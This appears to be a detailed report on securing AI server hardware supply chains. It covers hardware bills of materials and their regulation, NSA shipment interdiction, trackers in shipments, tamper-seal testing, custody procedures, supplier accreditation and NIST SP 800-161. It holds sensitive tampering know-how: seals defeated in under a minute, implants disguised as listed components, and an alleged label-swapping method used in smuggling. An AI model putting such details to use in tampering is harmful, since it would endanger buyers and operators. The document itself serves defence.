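The best evidence that parts can change between units of the same product comes from *Comparing Bills of Materials* (Tate, Jones and colleagues, 2024), a study from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. It compared HBOMs made from two units of one product. The first listed 156 parts and the second 169. When compared by name, 35 parts appeared only on the first list and 46 only on the second. The first unit had parts from 17 vendors and the second from 14, with 13 vendors in common.

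Some of these differences were real, because the manufacturer had switched to an equivalent part. Others were only in the lists, where someone had confused a 5 with an S or written the same part as "V17N" in one list and "V17N ZB11" in the other. A software search for similar names suggested 743 possible matches. Requiring matching parts to be in the same place in the product's structure reduced this to 21, so a list is much easier to check if it records which board each part is on.

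Official guidance does not call for a separate HBOM for each batch, although that is the obvious solution. CISA suggests that a new HBOM may be reasonable when the product's version changes, and CERT-In recommends one for each version or model. But a manufacturer can change capacitors several times without changing the version or model. CERT-In's advice to generate HBOMs automatically from production data is more useful here, since the factory's machines already need data on which parts to fit.

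### Who requires an HBOM?

Tate and colleagues judged in 2024 that hardware bills of materials were much less developed than software ones, and most of the tools and quality studies that Zhang and colleagues review concern software. Yet in one study of 186 open-source projects, only 7% of the software lists contained every required field. Hardware lists are unlikely to be more complete at first, because no program can scan a capacitor to find out who made it.

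Governments have moved in different directions:

| Rule or guidance | Is an HBOM required? |
|---|---|
| US rule on connected vehicles, 2025 | No, the final rule dropped the requirement |
| India's CERT-In guidelines, 2025 | Recommended, but not legally binding |
| US federal purchasing memo, 2026 | No, each agency decides |
| US approvals for foreign-made routers, 2026 | Yes, the applicant must file a detailed bill of materials |

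BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that issued the vehicle rule, says the rule restricts connectivity hardware linked to certain foreign adversaries and took effect on March 17, 2025. Companies would originally have had to submit an HBOM with their declarations of conformity. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns* says they must now keep records, which may include HBOMs, of how they investigated their supply chains. Sidley's *U.S. Department of Commerce Finalizes Connected Vehicles Supply Chain Restrictions* (2025) says BIS narrowed the rule after industry feedback to reduce the burden on carmakers.

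India's guidelines explicitly cover servers. They urge government bodies and essential services to require HBOMs in all hardware contracts, and their minimum fields include serial numbers and test results. AZB & Partners' *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025) points out that the guidelines are voluntary, even though some use the word "must".

In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew its common rules for software purchases. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called those rules burdensome and faulted them for neglecting insecure hardware. But the memo did not replace them with a hardware requirement. It lists CISA's framework as an optional reference for agencies.

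The strictest rule applies to routers. In March 2026 the FCC, the US communications regulator, added foreign-made consumer routers to its list of equipment that poses a national security risk. A manufacturer can apply for an exemption, called conditional approval. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) reports that the application must include a detailed bill of materials, each component's country of origin and any single points of failure. Approval lasts up to 18 months, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Routers to the Covered List*.

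The FCC (2026) announced further approvals under this process in August. The process also affects companies that don't make routers, such as 8devices, whose *Guidance for US FCC equipment authorization change* offers documentation to customers who build its wireless modules into their own products. But the manufacturer files its list with the government, so the rule gives a router's buyer no right to see it.

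More rules may follow. The FCC has asked for comments on using HBOMs more widely. A US executive order of August 2026 allows the energy secretary to block grid equipment because of who made its components or firmware. In *Executive Order 14421*, an article for the security company Finite State, McConnell (2026) expects the detailed rules around December 24 and warns that most utilities have no record of suppliers beyond the company named on the purchase order. None of these US rules is aimed at AI servers, so a US company buying GPU racks will usually have to negotiate for an HBOM in the contract.

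### Parts that nobody declared

Suppose an intruder in a warehouse solders a small chip onto the server board, beside the flash memory. The factory's HBOM still accurately describes the design, but it has no entry for the new chip. The buyer's software can compare every line with lists of banned companies and flawed parts without finding a problem, because it checks only the file. A signature on the HBOM wouldn't reveal the chip either, since the intruder doesn't need to change the file. A manufacturer that secretly added the chip could leave it off the HBOM.

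Someone therefore has to examine the board and compare it with the HBOM. Tate and colleagues showed that this can work when they compared two units and found a whole circuit board in only one of them. They had not expected the extra board and do not explain why it was there. CERT-In recommends regular audits to find hidden or undeclared components.

The detail in an HBOM limits how thorough an audit can be. If the HBOM lists only subassemblies, an inspector can't tell from it whether a small chip on the management module belongs there. If it lists every chip, an extra one should stand out, unless an intruder has disguised it as a capacitor. To catch that, the inspector needs a list of all the passive parts and their positions, and has to notice that a board with 212 listed capacitors appears to have 213. Substitutions make this harder, since any unexpected part might be an approved alternative.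 If the intruder hid the extra circuit inside the package of a listed chip, the part count would still match the HBOM.

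## What can happen to a server in transit, and how far do custody controls help?

To solder a chip onto a server board in a warehouse, an intruder needs time alone with the server. *Custody controls* are seals, records and procedures meant to deny the intruder that time or, failing that, to show the buyer that somebody opened the box. They matter most for parts that can't answer a signed challenge, such as cables and power supplies.

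### The NSA's interceptions

The best evidence of interdiction is an article in an internal NSA newsletter, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010). It describes how the agency intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment on the way to its targets and took them to a secret location. Employees there installed *beacons*, implants that later contact the agency over the network, then repackaged the equipment and sent it on to the original address.

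The article's example is equipment bound for Syria's state telecommunications company. One beacon made contact after several months, and the agency found that the device carried traffic for a mobile phone network as well as the internet. The agency could then collect the network's call records automatically, including the locations of the people on each call.

The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the article in 2014, using files Edward Snowden leaked. *Core Secrets*, a later article based on the same leak, quotes another NSA document that defines supply-chain operations as interdiction that modifies a target's equipment.

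The NSA's own documents therefore establish that it did this in 2010, but not how often or whether it still does. It is also unclear from the newsletter whether the beacons were extra chips or altered firmware, which matters because firmware measurements might expose only altered firmware. The often repeated detail that the agency repackaged devices "with a factory seal" has weaker support. Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers* quotes it from Greenwald's account, but the newsletter mentions only the repackaging.

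The months of silence may mean that the device was sitting in a storeroom or that the beacon was dormant. Either way, buyers can't rule out an implant after a week without suspicious traffic on a quarantine network.

### How Cisco responded

In May 2014, news reports named Cisco's products among those the NSA had altered. Cisco's general counsel wrote in *Internet Security Necessary for Global Technology Economy* that the company does not help any government weaken its products, and that governments should not interfere with lawful deliveries. According to Scuiletti (2014), *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*, chief executive John Chambers complained to President Obama in a letter dated May 15. Readers have only Cisco's word about its own conduct, but the NSA newsletter is consistent with it. The newsletter's author credits other intelligence agencies and NSA staff, and mentions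 no help from a manufacturer.

By March 2015, Cisco was also shipping equipment for its most worried customers to addresses that had nothing to do with them, according to security chief John Stewart in The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015). Other customers collected their equipment from a distributor in person. Cisco had also searched its routers for spy chips and found none. Stewart acknowledged that the company didn't necessarily know what to look for, so the search is weak evidence that the routers were clean.

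### Trackers in AI server shipments

AI servers have since faced a different kind of interference. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite US export controls. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments to catch such diversions.

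Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025) carries the full Reuters text. Two people with direct knowledge described the use of trackers in shipments, and five others in the AI server supply chain said they knew of trackers in shipments from makers such as Dell and Super Micro. Two of those five described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. Another person had seen pictures of resellers removing trackers.

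All of these people were anonymous, and no agency confirmed their account. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations declined to comment, and Dell said it was not aware of such a program. A later version of the story, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (The Nation, Thailand, 2025), adds NVIDIA's statement that it does not install secret trackers in its products.

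Court records support parts of the story. In a 1985 case, US customs officers intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it. An affidavit in an August 2025 case quotes a message telling one of the defendants to look carefully for trackers on servers with NVIDIA H200 chips. The message shows that smugglers expected trackers, but it doesn't show that these servers contained any.

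Nobody in the Reuters report described a tracker that read or altered data. But if agents placed trackers inside servers that had already left the factory, somebody else could place an implant there. The people in the supply chain did not know who installed the trackers or where on the route. One source said that agents sometimes have the company's consent and sometimes work without its knowledge. Only trackers installed without the company's knowledge would show that outsiders had got past a manufacturer's custody controls.

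### Hiding the destination

Shipping a server to an address unrelated to the buyer protects against an interceptor who picks out parcels by the name on the label. Stewart said such an interceptor would have to target every shipment. This practice does not protect against someone who can read the manufacturer's order records, and Stewart said that some risk would always remain.

Disguising the delivery address suits a router better than an AI rack. A full rack weighs more than a ton and needs a building with enough power and cooling, so it could plausibly be going to only a few places. Changing the route or the pickup time may be more practical.

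Concealment can also make an honest buyer look like a smuggler. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes an alleged scheme in which a company in Southeast Asia posed as the final user of about $2.5 billion worth of servers. A logistics company allegedly repackaged many of them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. A manufacturer that agrees to ship to a neutral address should therefore keep the true user and destination on file for export officials, and limit which employees can see this information.

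### What do freight standards protect against?

Once the manufacturer hands over a shipment, it depends on the carrier. Stewart said that equipment is "gone" once Cisco gives it to DHL or FedEx, according to CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses*, although he considered the risk of tampering low for most customers. Buyers can ask for carriers that meet a recognized standard, but the two best known had other dangers in mind:

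| | TAPA standards | C-TPAT |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | Transported Asset Protection Association | Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism |
| Run by | An industry association | US Customs and Border Protection |
| Main aim | Preventing cargo theft | Keeping weapons and contraband out of shipments to the United States |
| Typical measures | Alarms, cameras and access control in warehouses; secure trucks | Vetting of business partners; inspection and sealing of containers |
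| Checks the parts inside a server? | No | No |

TAPA's measures are more useful against tampering than C-TPAT's, because a guarded warehouse keeps out intruders as well as thieves. But a stock count that would reveal a theft won't reveal that somebody has altered a server and put it back. C-TPAT inspections do cover things that people add to a shipment, but at the scale of a container, so an inspector checking for hidden compartments won't find an extra chip on a circuit board.

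Neither standard offers much protection against a government. A vetted carrier will normally obey a lawful order to hand over a crate, and the officers who intercepted the Hughes shipment worked for the customs service itself.

### How well do seals work?

A *seal* records entry but, unlike a lock, does not resist it. Each seal needs a unique number so that an intruder can't simply replace it with another of the same type. *Defeating* a seal means opening and reclosing it, or substituting a counterfeit, without anyone noticing.

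Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States tested seals for years. They first defeated all 94 of the designs they tried, as Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, reported. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, added 198 more with the same result. The fullest figures come from Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006), in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, who analyzed 244 designs in detail:

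| Measure | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the fastest attack on each seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

A seal's price made almost no difference to how long it took to defeat. The seals' costs varied by a factor of 10,000, but each extra dollar added only 0.3 seconds on average.

These times are for one well-practiced person using low-tech methods. They somewhat understate the effort an attack takes because they leave out the practice, which often took much longer than devising the attack. The seals are at least 20 years old, but newer products can have similar weaknesses. *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024) describes five ways to hide the opening of a numbered security bag, three of which need only readily available materials and no help from the bag's manufacturer.

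A seal helps only if the person inspecting it can spot tampering. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) describes a test in which a college student tampered with packages by simple means, and 71 tamper-detection experts did no better than random guessing at spotting it. The test used product packaging, not server crates, but a loading-dock worker on a delivery schedule is unlikely to do better.

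Training can help. Johnston and colleagues found that 60% of the attacks had simple and cheap countermeasures, usually changes in how people install and inspect the seal, and another 27% had feasible but harder ones. Inspectors need to know the likely attacks on the seal they are checking and to practice on defeated samples. The 2002 study found that users almost never adopted even simple improvements. A buyer can test its own staff by slipping some reopened and resealed boxes into ordinary deliveries.

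### Seals that erase a secret

A conventional seal has to preserve the evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder a chance to repair it. Johnston and colleagues proposed *anti-evidence* seals, which hold secret information from the start and erase it when somebody opens the container, so the intruder has nothing to repair.

One prototype, the Time Trap, is a device with a light sensor that sits inside the container. Every minute it computes a new two-letter code from the time and a secret key. When light reaches the sensor, the device erases the key and permanently displays the time and the code for that minute. An intruder who opens the container can't work out which code should appear when the buyer opens it later. Each letter comes from a set of 13, so the intruder's single guess has a 1 in 169 chance of being right. A six-letter code would reduce this to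 about 1 in 4.8 million, provided the key was also much longer than the prototype's, which had only 65,535 possible values.

The parts cost $8, and the inspector can't skip the inspection because headquarters can ask for the code. Johnston and Warner warn that a dead battery looks the same as tampering, that an intruder may find a way past the sensor, and that there can be false alarms. They also say that nobody is interested in better seals.

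Sandia National Laboratories has tried a simpler approach, a prototype made of material that "bruises" when somebody tampers with it, according to DSIAC.

### Location trackers and intrusion switches

A buyer can put its own tracker in a shipment and inspect the crate more closely if it makes an unexplained stop or detour. But a tracker shows only its own position, and the resellers in the Reuters report routinely searched for trackers and removed them. Someone could also block the signal. Johnston and Warner suggest that a monitor should regularly send a secret "all OK" code instead of an alarm, so that a missing code warns the buyer. Codes will also go missing for harmless reasons during an air shipment, so the buyer has to compare any gaps with the flight schedule.

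Many servers also have a *chassis intrusion switch*, which detects when somebody removes the cover. A small battery can keep it working while the server is unplugged. The management controller typically logs these events, and a buyer should read the log before installation work adds new entries. The switch detects only the removal of the cover it is attached to, so it won't register a device plugged into an outside port. An intruder who controls the management controller may also be able to edit the log.

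HP TamperLock, which disabled an HP laptop in NIST's laboratory, goes further and lets the owner set the machine not to start after someone removes the cover. It is a useful model for servers, but a data center would need a way to unlock hundreds of machines after routine repairs. The manufacturer should also send the unlock password separately from the shipment.

### Receiving a server

A careful receiving procedure puts the checks in an order that preserves evidence:

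1. Two employees compare the seal numbers with a list that the manufacturer sent separately. If the list traveled with the crate, an intruder could have replaced both.
2. They photograph the crate and seals before opening anything, and note any damage on the carrier's receipt.
3. They open the crate together, read any sensors and record the serial numbers.
4. They read the chassis intrusion log, then move the server to a locked room with an isolated network.
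5. The server stays there until it passes its acceptance tests and a third person approves its release.

Having two people check a shipment makes it harder for one dishonest or hurried employee to accept it without a proper inspection. This offers little protection if both are dishonest, or if neither can recognize a seal that has been tampered with. The locked room matters as much as the isolated network because an intruder could otherwise alter the server after the tests.

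### Matching custody records with platform certificates

A custody record lists who held the server and when. Here is an invented one for the server with the EN-200 network card:

| Day | Event | Seal number |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The factory seals the crate and the carrier collects it | 4471 |
| Wednesday | The crate reaches an airport warehouse | 4471 |
| Thursday | A customs officer opens the crate and fits a new seal | 5820 |
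| Next Tuesday | The data center receives the crate | 5820 |

If the platform certificate check finds the wrong serial number on the network card, the custody record gives investigators reason to look first at Thursday's inspection and the five days the crate then spent in the warehouse. They shouldn't rule out people who handled the crate before then, because seal 4471 might not have shown an earlier opening. Without the certificate, the buyer would see only a routine customs inspection and have no reason to suspect the card.

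The certificate also protects the custody record against a swap of the whole machine. The Department of Justice alleges that the defendants in the $2.5 billion case staged thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses for inspection after the real servers had gone to China. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Another defendant, Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

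An inspector who compares stickers with a list could accept such a replica, but a machine that doesn't work can't answer a challenge to its TPM. Custody records should therefore identify each server by its TPM certificate as well as its serial number, and auditors should switch on a random sample.

Custody records help buyers find added devices that never report their presence, because an unexplained gap in the record could be a buyer's only reason to open the server.

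### Storage, repairs and returns

Freight standards and seals focus on the journey, but a server may spend much longer in storage. An intruder who needs 43 seconds to get past the seal and an hour to work on the board has a much better chance in a storeroom over a weekend than at a busy loading dock. The smuggling cases show how much work people can do in a warehouse. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes allegations that workers in several US warehouses replaced NVIDIA's labels on GPUs with those of a fake company. Buyers should treat stored servers as still in transit and repeat the acceptance tests when a server leaves storage, rather than rely on a pass from months earlier.

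Repairs are harder to control because the technician has a legitimate reason to open the server. The intrusion switch will record that the case was opened, but the entry looks the same whether the technician only replaced a memory module or also added something. The buyer can have an employee watch the work, check the inventory before and after, and accept a new signed parts list only if the differences match the repair order. Spare parts need the same custody records as new servers, since a card in a small box is easier to intercept than a rack.

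Returning a part can expose both its owner and the next customer to receive it. A failed drive may still hold model weights, so the owner should erase or destroy it before it leaves the data center. The manufacturer may repair a returned part and send it to another customer, whose delivery record will start at the repair center and won't show who had the part before. That customer's contract should therefore either require new parts or make the supplier disclose each part's history and reinstall its firmware from a trusted source.

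## What does accreditation of a trusted supplier establish?

Seals and custody records begin when the factory packs the chip, so they can't reveal a hidden circuit that an engineer added earlier. Attestation may not reveal it either. Buyers therefore need to know about the people and factories that made the chip, but few can inspect them. Under an accreditation program, one assessor inspects a supplier and many customers rely on the result.

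Accreditation establishes that an assessor found certain staff, procedures and facilities in place at a supplier on a certain date. This finding applies to the organization, and only the supplier's own records connect it to a particular chip.

### The US military's trusted suppliers

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), part of the US Defense Department, accredits companies that make chips for military and intelligence systems. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence based on the integrity of the people and processes that design, make and distribute the chips. A trusted source must keep a chain of custody, prevent tampering and protect chips from reverse engineering. It must also be unlikely to cut off supply.

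DMEA accredits individual services:

- chip design
- making masks, the patterned plates that print circuits on a wafer
- aggregation, which combines several customers' designs on one wafer
- foundry work, the manufacture of the wafers
- post-processing of the wafers
- packaging and assembly
- testing
- brokering, in which one company arranges the other services

A company is accredited only for the services listed on its certificate. The Defense Microelectronics Activity's *Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), a certificate for a division of BAE Systems, lists design, aggregation, brokering, packaging and testing. It does not list masks or foundry work, so a customer ordering a custom chip from that division would need other accredited suppliers for those two steps. The certificate was due for renewal after two years.

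Accreditation covers security clearances for the site and its staff, quality systems, process controls, a chain-of-custody plan, and internal and external audits, according to *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2024). The previous version (Chesebrough, 2023) adds that suppliers log materials and personnel and keep the work in their line of sight. It lists 83 accredited suppliers, including 16 foundries, and 193 accredited services as of September 2023. DMEA publishes the current list.

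The department's rules require its offices to buy from these suppliers when a chip is custom-made for military use. Chesebrough points out that the policy binds the department but not its contractors, so each program office must write the requirement into its contracts.

### How the newest factories moved out of reach

The program began with one company, IBM. The department and the NSA set it up in 2004 and eventually signed a ten-year contract with IBM, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). In 2015 IBM sold its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, which was foreign-owned. A U.S. House of Representatives hearing record describes IBM's foundry as the department's only US-based source of leading-edge chips.

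Chip makers name each generation of their manufacturing process by a length in nanometers, and smaller numbers mean newer processes. Merritt (2017), in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*, reported that the Defense Department's one trusted factory could not make chips on a process newer than 32 nanometers. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) estimates that the department would have had to start around 2018 to build an AI supercomputer when commercial companies did, and that its security rules would have restricted it to 90-nanometer chips. The two figures conflict, but both processes were well behind those used for commercial AI chips at the time.

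The department can't easily solve this problem with money. A leading-edge chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and the department orders many different chips in small numbers. Chesebrough puts the government's share of semiconductor demand at about 2%. The National Academies found that some leading chip companies avoid military business.

The department has since regained some access to advanced manufacturing. GlobalFoundries (2023) announced that its advanced factory in Malta, New York, had received accreditation, and DMEA has awarded the company a ten-year contract worth $3.13 billion. Chesebrough's 2024 chart shows trusted suppliers' processes down to 12 nanometers, but it classes 10, 7 and 5 nanometers as the state of the art.

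Another option is *split fabrication*, in which one factory makes the transistors and a trusted factory adds the upper layers of wiring. The first factory never sees the complete circuit, so its staff would find it harder to make a useful alteration. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access Study* notes that this would work with any first-stage factory the government chose.

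### Measuring the chip as well as vetting the factory

In May 2020 the department's research director for modernization told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) describes the planned replacement, *quantifiable assurance*. It assumes that nothing the department buys is safe until somebody has validated it, and has three steps:

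1. The engineers analyze the possible attacks on a chip, how serious each would be and what could counter it.
2. They choose countermeasures and justify accepting the risk that remains.
3. Evaluators check both pieces of work for errors and omissions.

For example, if the analysis of a custom radio chip from an ordinary commercial factory identifies altered masks as a serious threat, the plan might call for a laboratory to open sample chips and compare their circuits with the design.

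The results depend on good threat estimates, and the department had trouble getting them. It wanted the NSA to supply the threat analysis and help lead the work. In April 2021 the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate declined the leadership role because the agency couldn't expand its capacity in time. The department had already missed the January 1, 2021 legal deadline for its new supply chain standards.

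The Deputy Under Secretary for research and engineering objected to the Inspector General's criticism, arguing that the department could not plan a transition to the method because nobody had yet proved that it gave enough protection. This is a fair defense of the delay, but it also means the department had declared one method a failure before it knew whether its replacement worked.

An independent panel of 27 experts found in 2023 that combining the two approaches could reduce risk, as ExecutiveGov reported. The Department of Defense's current policy, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), allows for both. The department's offices must buy custom chips from accredited suppliers "when available", but they may also meet their needs through what the policy now calls *evidence-based assurance*, or through another risk-based method that the head of their organization approves. The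 evidence can include test results, a chip's security features and the use of an accredited supplier, but the policy doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

### Certificates for commercial products

Companies that sell to ordinary customers can apply for certification under the Open Trusted Technology Provider Standard (O-TTPS), also published as ISO/IEC 20243. The standard addresses counterfeit and maliciously altered products from design to disposal (ISO, *Information technology — Open Trusted Technology Provider Standard (O-TTPS)*, 2023). Linford and Szakal count 20 requirements for product development and 45 for supply chain security (*O-TTPS Overview*, 2022).

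The Open Group, the industry group that runs the program, describes two tiers in *How to Apply for Certification*. In the self-assessed tier, a company judges its own compliance and The Open Group reviews the application. In the third-party tier, the company proposes representative products for The Open Group to approve. The company then hires an assessor from an official list and supplies evidence that each product meets every requirement. The Open Group reviews the assessor's report before it issues a certificate. Since both tiers lead to certification, a buyer should ask which one a supplier used and whether the certificate covers the product on offer.

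*Common Criteria* is an international standard for evaluating product security. A laboratory tests a product against a *protection profile*, a list of requirements for products of that type. The National Information Assurance Partnership, the US body that oversees these evaluations, published the *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026), which applies to servers, including their GPUs, network cards and management controllers. The profile requires servers not to run firmware changed outside the approved update process. A stricter option adds protection against physical attacks.

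For a buyer worried about provenance, the profile's assumptions matter more than its tests. It assumes that the parts were sound when the server was built, that the builders were not hostile, that the manufacturer's main signing key is safe and that nobody tampered with the server before delivery. It also assumes that the root of trust contains nothing malicious, because nobody can verify this. These assumptions are reasonable for a laboratory, which can't watch every server leave the factory, but they mean that a certificate is not evidence against tampering in the factory or in transit. Common Criteria evaluations can also examine a manufacturer's sites, as those of smart card chips often do, but this profile makes the manufacturer responsible for protecting servers before delivery.

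Intel's Assured Supply Chain program keeps a processor on a fixed route through particular Intel sites, from wafer manufacture to the warehouse. Intel's older Transparent Supply Chain program instead compares a finished machine with its factory record. Processors in the Assured program have names ending in "A", and Intel says customers can view the countries on a processor's route and verify its chain of custody. A list of countries helps a buyer comply with sourcing rules, but it is weak evidence against tampering because a dishonest employee could work in any of them.

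At its launch in 2025, the program covered only some Core Ultra Series 2 processors for business laptops and desktops. Intel said it would focus on PCs when choosing further products, so a buyer of AI servers can't count on the program to cover them.

| Scheme | Who checks | How often | What the check covers | Penalty for failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMEA accreditation | DMEA | Every two years on the BAE certificate | Named chip services | Normally excluded from custom military chip work |
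| O-TTPS, self-assessed | The company; The Open Group reviews the application | Recertification, with no interval in the application guide | The products the company declares | No certificate or right to use the logo |
| O-TTPS, third-party | An approved assessor that the company hires | Same | Representative products | Same |
| Common Criteria profile | A testing laboratory | Once for each evaluated product | Security functions of a computer | No certificate |
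| Intel Assured Supply Chain | Intel; it names no outside auditor | None stated | Manufacturing route of some PC processors | None stated |

DMEA's penalty is the strongest because a supplier can lose a whole category of government work. The consequences under the other programs depend mostly on whether customers require a certificate.

### Does accreditation make chips safer?

The evidence is limited. Neither DMEA nor Chesebrough compares how often accredited and unaccredited suppliers deliver altered or counterfeit chips. The Inspector General examined the department's progress toward the new method, not how well either method works. The 2020 remark that the trusted foundry model had failed isn't evidence of tampering, since the director's stated reason for the change was access to state-of-the-art chips.

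Chesebrough, a contractor who does outreach for the program, argues that accreditation protects a chip before and during manufacture. The argument is good in principle, because a hidden circuit is much easier to prevent than to find afterward. But Chesebrough describes how the program should work and doesn't measure whether suppliers follow their procedures.

An audit can end up checking documents rather than practice, because an assessor can more easily confirm that a factory has a custody procedure than that workers follow it. Under O-TTPS, the assessor also relies on evidence that the company selected. Supporters can reply that a company must produce evidence for every requirement, which is harder than signing a questionnaire, but this argument holds only for the third-party tier, not for self-assessment.

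Insiders are a harder problem. A cleared engineer may take a bribe to alter a chip, and the custody log will show an authorized person doing authorized work. Close monitoring reduces the opportunity to tamper. An earlier Chesebrough presentation from 2022 argues that checks based on zero trust can complement accreditation. Insiders are the best reason to use both, because testing a chip doesn't depend on the engineer's honesty, while vetting and monitoring limit who can attempt an alteration that the tests might miss.

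The small number of suppliers also weakens the threat of losing accreditation. If only one accredited factory can make a chip, the department would hurt its own programs by removing that factory's accreditation. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) has begun to accredit security work separately from manufacturing. It reports that IBM received accreditation for security services tailored to an advanced US chip maker. Arrangements like this could bring more commercial factories into the program.

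An accredited factory's old manufacturing processes are a problem for a customer who needs leading AI processors, but they matter less to some other customers. The National Academies note that the department still needs older chips to maintain existing equipment, and an older accredited factory may be ideal for making them.

### Coverage of an AI server

Circuit boards have a separate scheme. The electronics industry association IPC introduced a list of trusted designers, fabricators and assemblers to fill gaps in existing accreditation programs (IPC, 2019). The standard behind the list, IPC-1791, was last revised in December 2025.

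| Step | Schemes that could apply | Limit for a commercial AI server |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | DMEA, O-TTPS | DMEA's purchasing rule covers only custom military chips |
| Wafer manufacture | DMEA, Intel Assured Supply Chain | Trusted suppliers' processes reach 12 nanometers; Intel's program launched only for PCs |
| Chip packaging and testing | DMEA, Intel Assured Supply Chain | The plant that packages the GPU may not be accredited |
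| Board manufacture and assembly | IPC-1791, O-TTPS | Each company decides whether to apply |
| Server assembly and firmware | O-TTPS, Common Criteria | Common Criteria tests the design and assumes honest assembly |
| Shipping | O-TTPS | The certificate covers the supplier's procedures, not a particular shipment |
| Repair and disposal | O-TTPS | An outside repair company needs its own certificate |

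The largest gap in accreditation is the GPU. DMEA's purchasing rule doesn't require the maker of a commercial GPU to be accredited, because the chip is not custom-made for a military use. The National Academies found in 2024 that most advanced commercial chips used for AI came from foreign-owned factories outside the United States.

O-TTPS has the widest reach because it covers a product's whole life and is open to any technology supplier. But a server maker's certificate mainly covers how that company chooses and manages its suppliers. It doesn't mean an assessor visited the factory that made the GPU, the plant that packaged it or the company that supplied its memory. A buyer who wants that assurance has to ask for each company's certificate, starting with the GPU's maker.

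## How does NIST SP 800-161 organise supply chain risk management, and is it followed?

NIST SP 800-161, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), sets out the US government's method for deciding what evidence a purchase needs, who checks it and what happens after a failure. NIST calls this work cybersecurity supply chain risk management, or C-SCRM. Buyers have to make these decisions because few have the resources to demand and check platform certificates, signed measurements, parts lists, custody records and proof of accreditation for every purchase.

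The first edition of SP 800-161 came out in April 2015. NIST published the current one, Revision 1, in May 2022 and corrected it in November 2024. NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management* page, last updated on November 12, 2026, lists no second revision. Two companion guides appeared in the summer of 2026, one on the minimum research a buyer should do on a supplier and the other on how to write plans for individual systems.

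### Three levels of an organization

Boyens and colleagues divide the work among three levels:

| Level | Who does the work | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enterprise | Senior executives | A strategy, a policy and a high-level implementation plan for the whole organization |
| 2. Mission and business process | Program managers, engineers and purchasing staff | Versions of those documents for each mission |
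| 3. Operational | System owners, developers and contracting staff | A C-SCRM plan for each system, listing its controls |

People at every level repeat the same four steps. They *frame* the risk (state their assumptions and how much risk they will accept), *assess* it, *respond* to it and *monitor* the results. Higher levels pass decisions about acceptable risk to lower levels, which report back. The head of the organization remains accountable for the outcome.

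The guide's appendix covers 20 families of *controls*, which are safeguards that an organization can select and adapt. Most come from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls. These five matter most for hardware:

| Control | What the organization does | Example for a server |
|---|---|---|
| SR-4, provenance | Records where systems and parts came from, and keeps the record current | Keeps the factory certificate and any delta certificates |
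| SR-9, tamper resistance and detection | Runs a program to prevent and detect tampering | Requires numbered seals and checks firmware measurements |
| SR-10, inspection | Inspects equipment at random, on a schedule or when something looks wrong | Opens a sample of delivered servers |
| SR-11, component authenticity | Keeps counterfeits out and reports any it finds | Challenges each GPU to prove that it holds its key |
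| SR-12, disposal | Disposes of parts and data by approved methods | Erases or destroys drives before they leave the building |

Diamond and colleagues link the device identities in their laboratory project to SR-9 and SR-11, and their monitoring for swapped parts to SR-10.

NIST also publishes three baselines, which are standard sets of controls for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. All three include inspection and component authenticity, but only the high one includes tamper resistance. None includes provenance, so an agency that starts from a baseline has to add that control itself.

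### Whom does the guide bind?

The guide applies to US federal agencies through the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), the 2014 law under which NIST writes security standards for the government. Circular A-130, from the White House budget office, gives agencies a year to comply with new or updated NIST standards and guidelines, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026). National security systems are exempt unless the officials responsible for them approve the guide's use.

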